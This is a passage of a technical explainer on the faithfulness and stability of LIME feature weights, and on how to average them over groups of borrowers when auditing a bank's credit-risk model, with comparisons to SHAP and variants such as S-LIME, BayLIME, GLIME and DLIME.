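| Higher | Highest quarter | 0.10 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Lowest quarter | Lower | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Higher | Lower | 0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |

A borrower with high debt and a high income has a predicted risk of 0.10, whatever their level of debt. LIME still gives debt a weight of 0.15 for this borrower, the same as for a poor borrower whose predicted risk does depend on debt. It gives the high earner's income a weight of −0.05, although falling into the lowest quarter of income would raise the predicted risk by 0.60. So LIME wrongly ranks debt above income for this borrower. Using the default kernel for ten features changes the debt weights by at most about 0.01.

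The general formula explains the pattern. Take a region that covers one bin in each of d features and raises the output by h. With p bins per feature and a wide kernel, this region contributes

- h / p^(d−1) to the weight of a feature whose value lies in the region's bin, and
- −h / ((p − 1) × p^(d−1)) to the weight of a feature whose value lies outside it.

The first contribution does not depend on whether the row's other features match the region. Garreau and von Luxburg call the resulting weights artefacts and reproduce them with a tree trained on a single bump. The same analysis covers random forests, which average many trees.

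They expect these artefacts to be less visible in tables with many features, because a row then lines up with a distant region less often. But according to the formula, the true signal shrinks too. If a region depends on five features and raises the risk by 0.60, it adds 0.60 / 256, or about 0.002, to each of the five weights for a borrower inside it. Yet changing any one of those features enough to leave the region would lower the borrower's predicted risk by 0.60.

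### Unrealistic borrowers

LIME samples features independently, which creates some unrealistic rows. Training does little to constrain the model's outputs for these rows, so the outputs may be almost arbitrary, but LIME still includes them in its averages.

Suppose no borrower in the youngest quarter has a job tenure in the longest quarter. The bank's model gives every real borrower a risk of 0.10 but would return 0.90 for this combination. When LIME explains an older borrower with long tenure, a quarter of the perturbed borrowers in the same tenure bin are young. The average output in that bin is 0.30, against 0.10 in the others, so tenure gets a weight of about +0.20. The weight correctly describes the model as a mathematical function, but tenure makes no difference to the risk the model gives any real borrower.

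A dishonest developer could exploit this. Dai and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that hide clearly unfair behaviour from both LIME and SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) attributes the weakness to how a model can behave on inputs unlike the real data (off the manifold). A model that can recognise artificial rows can discriminate against real applicants while treating the artificial ones fairly. An auditor comparing groups may then see no gap in the explanations even though the model discriminates.

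### Tests on models with known behaviour

Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME's faithfulness on text in their 2016 paper. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that at most ten words affected any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words. The result does not carry over to tables, which LIME perturbs differently. The test also checked only which words LIME found, not how large their weights were.

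For tabular data, Hammer and colleagues used synthetic datasets in which the outcome depended on the features linearly, smoothly but non-linearly, or piecewise with sudden steps. They trained a neural network on each and compared the explanations with the network's response to small changes in its inputs. Their error measure is roughly the mean squared error of the estimated slopes, so lower is better.

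| Explanation | Linear | Non-linear | Piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.00 | 0.43 | 3.20 |
| SHAP | 0.09 | 1.61 | 4.38 |
| Random numbers | 5.98 | 6.00 | 8.81 |

LIME's error was near zero on the linear data, but on the piecewise data it was more than a third of the error of random numbers. A test of rankings would not have shown this difference. On one such measure, LIME scored 0.79 on both datasets. LIME's weights are not slopes when it bins features, so the near-zero error on the linear data suggests that the researchers ran it without bins. SHAP values are not slopes either, so the error measure puts SHAP at a disadvantage.

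Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two real datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality. They kept the models with an error within 15 percent of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine, all tree-based. They then shifted one feature at a time and compared the change in output with the feature's weight. The rank correlation for LIME was 0.71 on houses and 0.31 on wine, slightly higher than SHAP's 0.63 and 0.29, where random weights would give zero. Of the features that LIME rated as nearly irrelevant, 30 percent on houses and 26 percent on wine still shifted the prediction or the explanation by more than the tolerance.

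Of their tests, the one on the size of the weights is most relevant to the bank, because the analyst subtracts one average weight from another. If the largest weight is twice the second largest, shifting the first feature should change the output about twice as much. LIME failed this test on 33 percent of house rows and 69 percent of wine rows. If the researchers used LIME's default bins, some failures are unsurprising, because shifting a feature by a fixed amount measures something different from comparing bins. An analyst who reads the weights as effects of changing a feature would also confuse the two.

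Pereira and colleagues report much weaker results. They grouped the models by accuracy. For rows that every model classified correctly, LIME's average faithfulness score ranged from −0.08 to 0.28 across these groups, and Kernel SHAP's ranged from 0.28 to 0.57. But they ran LIME with 200 perturbed rows and a kernel width of 0.1, whereas the defaults are 5,000 rows and 0.75√d. Under the kernel formula in LIME's library, a width of 0.1 gives a perturbed row at distance 1 an influence of about 10⁻²², so very few rows could have affected the fit. The researchers also link LIME's uneven scores to such settings.

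Bouyahia and Kalogeratos found that the average R² of linear surrogates for their neural network ranged from 0.24 on images of handwritten digits, treated as a table, to 0.89 on a diabetes dataset. Replacing the linear surrogate with a decision tree raised R² on California house prices from 0.30 to 0.89, but lowered it on the diabetes data from 0.89 to 0.56. Because fidelity varies this much between datasets, an analyst has to check it on the bank's own model and data.

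### When LIME and SHAP disagree

Many analysts check LIME against SHAP. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one said the values themselves are not directly comparable between methods.

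Signs are not always comparable either. Under the bank's linear model, the man who earns 39,000 has a LIME weight of +0.005 for income. SHAP compares his income with the overall average of 34,000 and gives −0.002 × 5 = −0.010. The signs are opposite, but both calculations are correct. With binned LIME, opposite signs therefore don't imply that a prediction can be trusted under only one of the explanations, although one interviewee concluded this after seeing two explanations that gave bankruptcy opposite signs for the same loan denial.

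Krishna and colleagues also compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different types of models. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that on German credit data, LIME shared six of its ten most important features with the SHAP methods. The standard version of this dataset has 20 features. If the study used all 20, two random sets of ten would share five on average, so LIME and SHAP agreed barely more than by chance.

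Practitioners have no established way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues conducted a separate survey of 24 data scientists. In 86 percent of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP doesn't prove that either is right, because they can share an error. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* describes how Kernel SHAP replaces absent features with values from a background dataset. Like LIME, Kernel SHAP can therefore combine one borrower's age with another's job tenure. In the example of the impossible young borrowers with long tenure, SHAP gives an older borrower's tenure a value of +0.10, and LIME gives it +0.20. Both values indicate that long tenure raises the risk, although the model assigns the same risk to every real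 borrower.

Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes this approach, with an adjustable setting for how much the methods disagree. Agreement about such a model comes partly from the training objective, so it is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

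Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the model's output. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions for a row add up to the difference between the model's output for that row and the model's average output. It is linear if, for an additive model, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own part of the model. The theorem also requires a rich enough model class, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

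LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues place LIME among the methods that approximate a model near one row, whose main weakness is that they may mislead about larger changes to that row. Default LIME for tables hardly fits that description, because distant rows keep much of their influence on the fit. It therefore depends on how the model behaves far from the explained row, which is one of the two problems the researchers identify in SHAP.

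Binned LIME has a similar limit, which can be shown without a theorem. The weight only compares averages between bins, so LIME can assign the woman the same income weight for two models even if, within her bin, predicted risk falls with income in one and rises in the other. We therefore can't tell from the weight whether a pay rise would lower her predicted risk.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make standard attributions fail, even for very simple functions. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail. For the bank, this could mean giving age and job tenure one joint score.

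Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know, then query the model many times to find out. If the bank wants to know how income affects the woman's predicted risk, it can enter her row with incomes of 30,000, 35,000, 50,000 and so on, leave everything else unchanged, and record the outputs.

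## How stable a LIME weight is

Suppose a second analyst at the bank explains the same woman's prediction and gets an income weight of −0.04 instead of −0.08. The bank's argument depends on this not happening. A weight can change for four reasons: LIME may draw different perturbed rows because the random seed differs, the borrower's row may change slightly, the analyst may choose other settings, or the bank may retrain the model. The effect of each change needs to be measured separately, since a weight that is stable under one may be unstable under another.

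### A different random seed

LIME calculates each weight from a random sample of perturbed rows, so the weight has a sampling error, like the result of an opinion poll. With a wide kernel, about 1,250 of the 5,000 rows fall into the woman's income bin and 3,750 fall outside it. The weight is the difference between the average outputs of these two sets of rows. Its standard deviation across seeds is therefore roughly

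s × √(1/1,250 + 1/3,750) = 0.033 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the outputs that remains once the surrogate has accounted for the other features. If s is 0.15, the weight has a standard deviation of 0.005, and 95 percent of runs would put the woman's income weight between −0.09 and −0.07. With 200 perturbed rows instead of 5,000, the standard deviation would be 0.024. Rare categories are noisy for the same reason. If 1 percent of borrowers live in housing provided by an employer, only about 50 perturbed rows share that category, and the standard deviation of its weight is 0.021.

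A narrow kernel acts like a smaller sample because a few nearby rows have most of the influence. For ten features with four bins each, the default width loses almost no information. At a width of 0.75, the 5,000 rows carry about as much information as 750 rows with equal influence, and at 0.5, about as much as three. Consistent with this, Garreau and von Luxburg found that their convergence theorem is of little practical use for widths below 1 when a table has more than about ten features.

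Researchers measure this kind of stability by explaining the same row repeatedly, but the result can depend on how they compare the explanations. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used cosine similarity, and standard LIME scored between 0.980 and 0.999 on all eight of their datasets. In *ITL-LIME*, Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the three most important features across five runs, for 40 rows from each of four small datasets on diabetes and student depression. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. LIME's averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.92, depending on the dataset and the model. Two lists that share two of their three features score 0.5, so an average of 0.79 could mean that about four in ten pairs of runs disagreed on one feature.

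The datasets and models differ, but the difference in measures could produce such a contrast by itself. Suppose one run gives four features weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.051 and 0.049, and the next run swaps the last two values. The cosine similarity is above 0.999, yet one of the top three features has changed. Neither measure detects a proportional change in all the weights. If a second run made every weight 50 percent larger, both would show perfect stability, although every figure in the bank's comparison would have changed. The bank therefore needs the standard deviation of each weight across seeds, in units of predicted risk.

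Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, keep the sizes of the weights in view. They explained 50 rows from each of four datasets 50 times and estimated the distribution of each feature's weight across the runs. The distance between two features is 1 minus the overlap of their distributions, as a share of the area that the two cover together. An explanation is k-stable if its top k features are all at least 0.9 apart, and the researchers look for the largest such k. When the distributions are normal and equally wide, the distance is

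d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ

where Δ is the difference between the two average weights, σ is the standard deviation across runs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0.9 requires Δ to be about 2.7σ. If the bank's weights have a standard deviation of 0.005, two of them must differ by at least 0.013 before this test accepts their order.

For random forests, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME on every row of the customer-churn and diabetes datasets, where SHAP values hardly changed between runs. LIME at least matched SHAP on 36 percent of rows in the heart-disease data and 16 percent in the phone-price data. A low score can occur because two features really are equally important, not because the method is poor. When Conti and colleagues moved the true importances closer together in simulations, LIME's k-stability fell. A longer list of top features can also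 be more reliable than a shorter one. In the churn data, LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest in about 60 percent of rows, but its top four were in only about 30 percent.

LIME weights tend to be less stable in tables with many columns, so the bank's table, with only ten, is a much easier case. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, studied models that predict the outcome of a business process from the sequence of steps so far. They encoded each sequence as a long row of 0s and 1s, and explained ten sequences from each of 22 datasets with ten seeds. For a neural network, LIME's stability index ranged from 0.28 to 0.96, where 1 is best, and it tended to be lower for datasets with longer sequences (a rank correlation of −0.66). For XGBoost, a tree-based model, the correlation was only −0.16.

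### A nearly identical row

When LIME bins numeric features, a small change in a row affects the explanation only if it moves a value into a different bin. If the woman's income falls from 42,000 to just under 40,000, her income weight changes from −0.08 to +0.005, while her predicted risk rises by only 0.004.

How often this happens depends on how close she is to the boundary. Suppose her reported income contains a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percent, or 1,260. It then falls below 40,000 about 6 percent of the time. For a borrower who earns 40,100, the figure is 47 percent, so that borrower's income weight is almost equally likely to be −0.08 or +0.005. An average stability score for the whole table would hide this difference between the two borrowers.

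Some researchers measure sensitivity with a local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio of the change in an explanation to the change in the row. Raza and colleagues report values between 0.88 and 1.28 for LIME after adding small amounts of noise to continuous features and resampling categorical ones. For LIME with bins, this ratio has no upper limit, because two incomes on opposite sides of a bin boundary can be arbitrarily close while their weights still differ by 0.085. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether any noisy rows cross a boundary.

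Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a credibility index that averages over such changes. For each of 100 rows, they made 20 copies with small random changes to the numerical features and explained every copy. The index for a row is

max(0, 1 − D/M)

where M is the size of the original explanation and D is the average change in it. Both are weighted sums over the features, in which the most important feature counts twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. A score of 1 means that nothing changed, and 0 means that the changes were at least as large as the explanation itself. The table shows the average scores on German credit data, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, for four tree-based models.

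| Model | Accuracy | Index with LIME | Index with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.770 | 0.791 | 0.973 |
| CatBoost | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.969 |
| XGBoost | 0.790 | 0.654 | 0.894 |
| LightGBM | 0.765 | 0.636 | 0.930 |

With LightGBM, small changes to an applicant's row changed the LIME explanation by an average of 36 percent of its size. Much of this may be seed noise, because LIME draws new perturbed rows for each copy unless the user resets the seed. The version of SHAP the researchers used is exact for tree-based models and has no sampling error. The changes to the rows were also very small. The procedure standardises the features, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 percent of each standardised value, which is 3 percent of the original value's distance from the average. An applicant with a nearly average income would get almost no noise in that feature.

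When Văduva and colleagues counted all features equally, LIME's scores on this dataset fell to between 0.31 and 0.46. This fits the sampling explanation, since an error of 0.005 is 5% of a weight of 0.10 but 50% of a weight of 0.01. An analyst who compares groups on a minor feature can therefore expect less stable weights than these headline scores indicate.

An explanation may also change because the model's output changes, as happens near a threshold in a decision tree. With SHAP, the researchers found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the stability of a random forest's explanations and the stability of its predictions, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 for the other three models. Stable explanations are therefore partly a sign of a smooth model, and a faithful explanation of a model with sudden steps has to change suddenly in places.

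LIME weights that are stable across seeds can still vary between similar rows. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared each row's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data. On Californian house prices, repeated LIME explanations of the same row had a cosine similarity of 0.999, but those of neighbouring rows averaged 0.834. For images of handwritten digits, the two figures were 0.980 and 0.654. Some of these differences may be justified, because nearest neighbours can be some distance apart, especially in tables with many columns.

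### Other settings

Changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a weight, as it did for one feature in Garreau and von Luxburg's wine data. All four weights they plotted were zero at a width of zero and levelled off at large widths, and the sign reversed at widths in between.

When a model contains an interaction, the sign of a LIME weight can depend on the kernel width. Suppose that debt in the highest quarter raises the predicted risk by 0.20 for borrowers in one age bin and lowers it by 0.10 in the other three, and that LIME explains a high-debt borrower in the first bin. With a very wide kernel, the debt weight is 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.75 × 0.10 = −0.025. At the default width for ten features, it is −0.020. Each weight is a correct average of debt's effect, but a narrower kernel shifts the mix toward perturbed borrowers in the same age bin, so the weight reaches zero at a width of about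 1.1 and rises to +0.034 at 0.75.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, to avoid those at which the weights vanish or change sign, and they consider the default satisfactory. However, larger widths make the explanation less local. The OptiLIME variant searches for the width that best balances fidelity and stability for each row. This complicates comparisons between groups, because two borrowers' weights may then refer to neighbourhoods of different sizes.

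The number of bins affects a LIME weight even when the model is linear and the kernel width has no effect. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this with their ten vanishing weights when they changed from four bins to five. Suppose the borrowers' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and each additional year lowers the predicted risk by 0.002.

| Age | Weight with four bins | Weight with five bins |
|---|---|---|
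| 33 | +0.013 | +0.020 |
| 39 | +0.013 | 0 |
| 41 | −0.013 | 0 |
| 47 | −0.013 | −0.020 |

The model treats a year of age the same way for all four borrowers. With four bins, the weights of the 39-year-old and the 41-year-old have opposite signs. With five, both borrowers fall into the middle bin and their weights are zero. If one group of borrowers is concentrated around age 40, the number of bins can determine whether age seems to matter for that group.

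Finer bins reduce the jumps in the weight at bin boundaries. For a linear model with p bins, the jump between adjacent bins is p/(p − 1) times the difference between their average contributions to the output, and this difference shrinks as p grows. But finer bins also contain fewer perturbed rows each, so the standard deviation of the weight across seeds rises from 0.005 with four bins to about 0.010 with 20. Switching off binning removes the boundaries but changes what the weight measures.

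An analyst can test for such effects by repeating the whole comparison with several widths and numbers of bins. Seed noise mostly averages out over thousands of borrowers, but a setting can shift many weights in the same direction, and that shift can remain in the group average.

### A retrained model

Models that predict equally well can use different features. Suppose older borrowers have nearly always held their jobs for longer. One version of the bank's model might rely on age and ignore job tenure, while another, trained with a different seed, does the reverse. The two versions give real borrowers almost the same predictions. With enough perturbed rows, LIME assigns no weight to tenure in the first and no weight to age in the second. Both explanations are correct, so improving LIME wouldn't remove the difference between them.

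To measure this kind of stability, the bank could train 20 models on random resamples of its table, keep those with nearly the same accuracy, and explain the same borrowers with the same settings each time. If LIME uses enough perturbed rows to keep seed noise small, the standard deviation of a weight across the models would show how much the weight depends on the training run.

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that models with similar outputs get similar explanations. For ten features, four bins and the default width, their bound allows the two explanations as a whole to differ by up to 14 times the largest difference between the models' outputs. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit for a single weight. If the outputs differ by at most 0.01 on every row that LIME might generate, each of the two averages behind the weight can differ by at most 0.01, so the weight can differ by at most 0.02.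 The age model and the tenure model may agree to within 0.01 for real borrowers but differ by 0.20 for a young borrower with an impossibly long tenure, so the 0.02 limit may not apply to their weights.

The stability of explanations can change with the model. The four models of German credit risk had accuracies between 0.765 and 0.795, but their LIME credibility scores differed by more than 0.15. Văduva and colleagues also trained LightGBM on employee records with and without SMOTE, a technique that adds synthetic examples of the rarer outcome. SMOTE raised the accuracy from 0.864 to 0.874 but cut the credibility of the SHAP explanations from 0.936 to 0.700. Yaacov and colleagues found that LIME's stability scores for a neural network and for XGBoost on the same 22 datasets had a rank correlation of only 0.43. The bank therefore can't assume that a stability test on one model applies to its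 replacement.

Whether retraining matters depends on the claim. An auditor who asks how the current model treats women needs to examine only that model. If the bank wants to claim that income generally matters more in its assessments of women, the gap should still be there after the next retraining.

### Methods that make explanations more stable

Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same weights each time, but those weights still contain sampling error. Drawing more perturbed rows reduces the error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many rows. Explaining 10,000 borrowers with 20,000 perturbed rows each requires 200 million model predictions.

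S-LIME (2021) sets the number of perturbed rows by testing after each batch whether more are needed. It uses a hypothesis test based on the central limit theorem to check whether the leading feature is ahead of the next one by more than chance would explain. If not, it draws more rows. Near-ties require many rows. With the bank's numbers, meeting the 2.7σ standard would take about 214,000 rows for two weights that differ by 0.002. No number of rows would separate two equal weights, so the procedure needs an upper limit. S-LIME is also designed to make the choice of features stable, which isn't enough for the bank to compare the sizes of weights.

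Bayesian versions of LIME treat each weight as uncertain. BayLIME combines LIME's estimate with a prior, which is an assumption about the weight made before the run. Suppose the prior for income is −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and LIME returns −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The combined estimate is −0.074. Differences between seeds shrink by a fifth, but the estimate moves 0.006 towards the prior, whether or not the prior is right. If an analyst used different priors for women and men, the priors alone could create a gap between the two groups' weights.

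BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues proposed in 2021, reports an interval around each weight and estimates how many more perturbed rows would narrow that interval to a chosen width. The intervals help analysts avoid overinterpreting small weights. However, each interval applies only to one set of bins, one kernel width and one model, so a weight with a narrow interval around −0.02 could be +0.03 at another kernel width.

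Standard LIME draws perturbed rows broadly and then gives distant ones less weight, which wastes most of the sample when the kernel is narrow. GLIME builds the kernel into the sampling, so nearby rows appear more often and all rows count equally. In the bank's table, a kernel width of 0.75 would mean drawing the borrower's own bin 45 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. All 5,000 rows would then count fully, instead of having the effect of about 750. The analyst still has to choose the neighbourhood size, and the result still depends on it.

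DLIME removes all randomness. It groups the training rows into clusters, finds the cluster that best matches the explained row, and fits the surrogate to the real rows in that cluster. Using real rows avoids artificial borrowers but brings back the correlations between features, so job tenure can receive weight that belongs to age. Raza and colleagues point out that small tables may also produce poor clusters. Their method, ITL-LIME, adds real rows from a larger, related dataset, so the bank would need to have one.

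The table shows the range of average scores for each method in two studies. The first score column gives the overlap between the top three features in repeated runs, and the other two give cosine similarity across runs and R², which measures fidelity.

| Method | Top-three overlap (Raza and colleagues) | Cosine similarity (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos) | R² (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos) |
|---|---|---|---|
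| LIME | 0.79–0.92 | 0.980–0.999 | 0.24–0.89 |
| S-LIME | 0.94–1.00 | 0.985–0.999 | 0.41–0.85 |
| BayLIME | 0.95–1.00 | 0.910–0.951 | 0.40–0.89 |
| GLIME | not tested | 0.987–0.999 | 0.42–0.91 |
| DLIME | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.26–0.76 |

BayLIME was more stable than LIME in the first study and less stable in the second. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used a weak prior, which should hardly change the estimates, so the lower scores probably come more from the implementation than from the Bayesian approach. They also describe S-LIME as adjusting the size of the neighbourhood, so the two studies may not have tested the same procedure. GLIME was about as stable as LIME across seeds, but its R² was higher on all eight datasets.

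DLIME was perfectly stable but not reliably faithful. Its R² was higher than LIME's on four datasets and lower on the other four, and on Californian house prices it explained only 26 percent of the variation in the model's outputs. On all eight datasets, DLIME's explanations for neighbouring rows were less similar than LIME's, possibly because neighbouring rows can fall in different clusters. In every test by Raza and colleagues, however, DLIME had higher fidelity than LIME and was less sensitive to small changes.

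A deterministic explanation can therefore be wrong even though it is the same on every run. Standard LIME is nearly deterministic when it uses enough perturbed rows. With a million rows, every run would give the high earner in the decision-tree example almost exactly the same misleading debt weight of +0.15.

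## Averaging LIME weights over a group

Even if every LIME weight were faithful and stable, the analyst at the bank would still have to reduce several thousand of them to one number for women and one for men. Analysts use at least six formulas for this, which measure different things and can rank different features as most important in the same group.

### Six formulas

Let w_ij be the LIME weight of feature j in the explanation of row i, and let the group have n rows.

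- Signed mean: (1/n) Σ w_ij. Do the group's values of this feature raise or lower the predicted risk on average, compared with other values?
- Mean absolute weight: (1/n) Σ |w_ij|. How large is the feature's weight in a typical explanation, whatever its sign?
- Top-k share: the share of rows in which |w_ij| is among the k largest. How often would someone who reads only the top k features see this one?
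- Average rank: the feature's mean position when the analyst orders each row's features by |w_ij|. Where does it usually stand among the others?
- Normalised weight: (1/n) Σ ( |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_ik| ). What portion of each explanation does the feature account for?
- Square-root importance: √( Σ |w_ij| ). Which features should a small selection of explanations cover?

For example, a group might consist of four borrowers under 30, one from each quarter of existing debt, none of whom has recently paid late. Their debt weights are −0.20, −0.067, +0.067 and +0.20, as in the earlier four-bin example. If the model is additive and recent late payments raise the predicted risk by 0.10, all four get a weight of −0.10 for not having any. Each also gets a weight of +0.04 for age, and the other features have zero weight.

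| Measure | Existing debt | Late payments | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Mean absolute weight | 0.133 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Top-1 share | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Normalised weight | 45.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% |
| Square-root importance | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

Late payments rank first by signed mean, but debt ranks first by mean absolute weight. Debt's signed mean is zero because its positive and negative weights cancel, even though going from the lowest debt bin to the highest adds 0.30 to the predicted risk. The top-1 share and the average rank don't distinguish debt from late payments, since each has the larger weight for two of the borrowers.

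Ranks and normalised weights are risky for comparing groups because they also depend on the weights of the other features. Suppose income has an absolute weight of 0.05 for every borrower, while the absolute weights of the other features sum to 0.15 for women and 0.20 for men. Income's normalised weight is then 25 percent for women and 20 percent for men.

The square-root formula comes from SP-LIME (submodular pick), a companion method to LIME that chooses which explanations to show someone who has time for only a few. SP-LIME scores a set of rows by adding up the importance of every feature that has a non-zero weight in at least one of them. It then repeatedly adds the row that raises the score most, which guarantees at least 63 percent of the best possible score. *L2GTX* (2026) applies the square-root formula to clusters of patterns in time series.

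Square-root importance suits that purpose but not comparisons between groups. It uses a sum instead of a mean, so a group of 900 borrowers gets three times the importance of a group of 100 with identical explanations. The row selection also needs sparse explanations. If every explanation contains all ten of the bank's features, one row covers them all, and SP-LIME's choice of a second row is arbitrary. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) cites van der Linden and colleagues' argument that submodular pick is a limited guide to a model's global behaviour, and that the choice of aggregation formula affects how well the combined explanations perform.

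### Why the signed mean vanishes for the whole population

With default bins, the signed mean has a property that makes it easy to misread. Suppose the model is additive. Let m_b be the feature's average contribution to the output in bin b, and let m̄ be the mean of these averages over all p bins. Garreau and von Luxburg's result for additive models then simplifies, at any kernel width, to

w_b = p/(p − 1) × (m_b − m̄)

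for every row in bin b. Adding up the weights of the p bins gives

Σ w_b = p/(p − 1) × (Σ m_b − p × m̄) = 0

because p × m̄ is the same sum as Σ m_b. If each bin holds an equal share of the population, the signed mean is this sum divided by p, which is also zero.

In the bank's linear model, for example, the four income weights are +0.048, +0.027, +0.005 and −0.080, which add up to zero. The sum would still be zero if the model's income coefficient were ten times as large, so the signed mean over all borrowers contains no information about how much the model uses income.

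With a very wide kernel, the result holds for any bounded model, including one with interactions, because the weight then depends only on the average output in the row's own bin. In the decision-tree example, a quarter of borrowers have a debt weight of +0.15 and the rest have −0.05, so the average is again zero. At the default width, interactions can make the average differ slightly from zero.

A subgroup's signed mean need not be zero. For an additive model, it equals the sum of the four bin weights, each multiplied by the share of the subgroup in that bin. Suppose half the borrowers are women, and 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of them fall into the four income bins, from lowest to highest. Their signed mean is +0.020. Men make up the rest of each bin, so their signed mean is −0.020. The signs are opposite because the signed means of two groups that make up the whole population must cancel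 when weighted by group size. The opposite signs alone therefore don't show that income counts against women and in favour of men.

Dividing the signed mean for women by the signed mean for the population therefore doesn't show how many times as important income is for women, because the true population mean is zero. In a random test set of 1,000 borrowers, the overall mean would typically differ from zero by about 0.0015, so the ratio could be near 13 or near −13, depending on which borrowers were in the sample. A ratio of mean absolute weights avoids this problem.

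Analysts can also use the zero-mean result to check reported figures. In the bank's original argument, the average income weight was −0.09 for women and −0.05 for men. If the test borrowers resemble the training table and the model is roughly additive, default LIME can't produce two negative averages. LIME without bins can, so an analyst who reports such numbers should confirm that binning was off.

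The proof holds only if each bin contains the same number of cases, which isn't true of yes/no features. Suppose a share q of borrowers has recent late payments, and these raise the predicted risk by Δ. LIME then gives the feature a weight of +Δ for borrowers with late payments and −Δ for the others, so the mean signed weight is (2q − 1) × Δ. With q = 0.20 and Δ = 0.10, this mean is −0.06, even though the feature raises the risk. The mean absolute weight is 0.10 for any value of q.

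### Choices that change the result

When feature selection leaves a feature out of some explanations, how the analyst counts the missing weights can create or remove a gap between groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the need to choose the number of features as a drawback of LIME. Suppose the analyst asks for five of the ten features, and job tenure appears in 20 percent of women's explanations and 60 percent of men's, always with an absolute weight of 0.10. If missing weights count as zero, the mean is 0.02 for women and 0.06 for men. If the analyst excludes them, both means are 0.10.

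*NormLime* (2019) takes the second approach. It averages a feature's relative importance over only the explanations that include it, and assigns zero if none do. Because this average doesn't account for how often a feature appears, it can rank a feature that appears in one explanation above one that appears in all of them. Counting missing weights as zero comes closer to measuring importance across the whole group, though it slightly understates features that narrowly miss being selected.

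Categorical features cause problems when the table stores them as one-hot columns, with a separate 0/1 column for each category. LIME then draws the columns independently and can create a borrower who both rents and owns. Suppose a linear model adds 0.06 to the risk for renting, −0.04 for owning and 0 for living in an employer's housing. A renter gets weights of +0.06, +0.04 and 0 in the three columns, which add up to 0.10. Adding 0.05 to all three coefficients and subtracting 0.05 from the model's constant leaves every real borrower's prediction the same, but changes the renter's weights to +0.11, −0.01 and −0.05. These weights add up to 0.05 and their absolute values add up to 0.17, whereas both sums were 0.10 before.

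If the analyst instead gives LIME a single categorical column for housing status, and one-hot encodes it only when querying the model, the renter's weight is about 0.10 under both versions (assuming 60 percent of borrowers own, 39 percent rent and 1 percent live in an employer's housing). A mean over one-hot columns may therefore differ between two models that make the same prediction for every real applicant.

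The class that LIME explains affects the signed mean. If the analyst explains each borrower's predicted class instead of "default" for everyone, the sign reverses for borrowers the model predicts will repay. Suppose every borrower in two groups has an income weight of −0.08 for "default". If the model predicts repayment for 90 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other, the signed means become +0.064 and +0.016. The mean absolute weight doesn't change with two classes, but it can with three or more, since each class has its own weights.

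Bins can come from the whole table or, with one explainer per group, from each group separately. With separate bins and an additive model, the zero-mean result applies within each group, so the signed mean for income is zero for both women and men, whatever their incomes. The mean absolute weight is still informative, but for a linear model it is proportional to the spread of the group's own values. If women's incomes are half as spread out as men's, their mean absolute weight is half as large. If the model is additive, common bins at least give the same weight to a woman and a man in the same bin. Common bins also have to span both groups, because Garreau and von Luxburg's theory does not cover rows outside the range of the supplied table.

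Finally, the average describes only the kind of rows that the analyst explains, such as rejected applicants or rows that SP-LIME selects for variety. A random sample of the whole table represents the population but may contain few members of a small group. If 10 percent of borrowers belong to a minority, 50 random rows will include about five of them. Drawing a fixed number of rows at random from each group is better.

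Explaining a larger sample takes longer. In *RL-LIM*, Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) measured about 30 seconds per LIME explanation on a dataset of roughly 600,000 Facebook posts. At that rate, 1,000 explanations would take more than eight hours.

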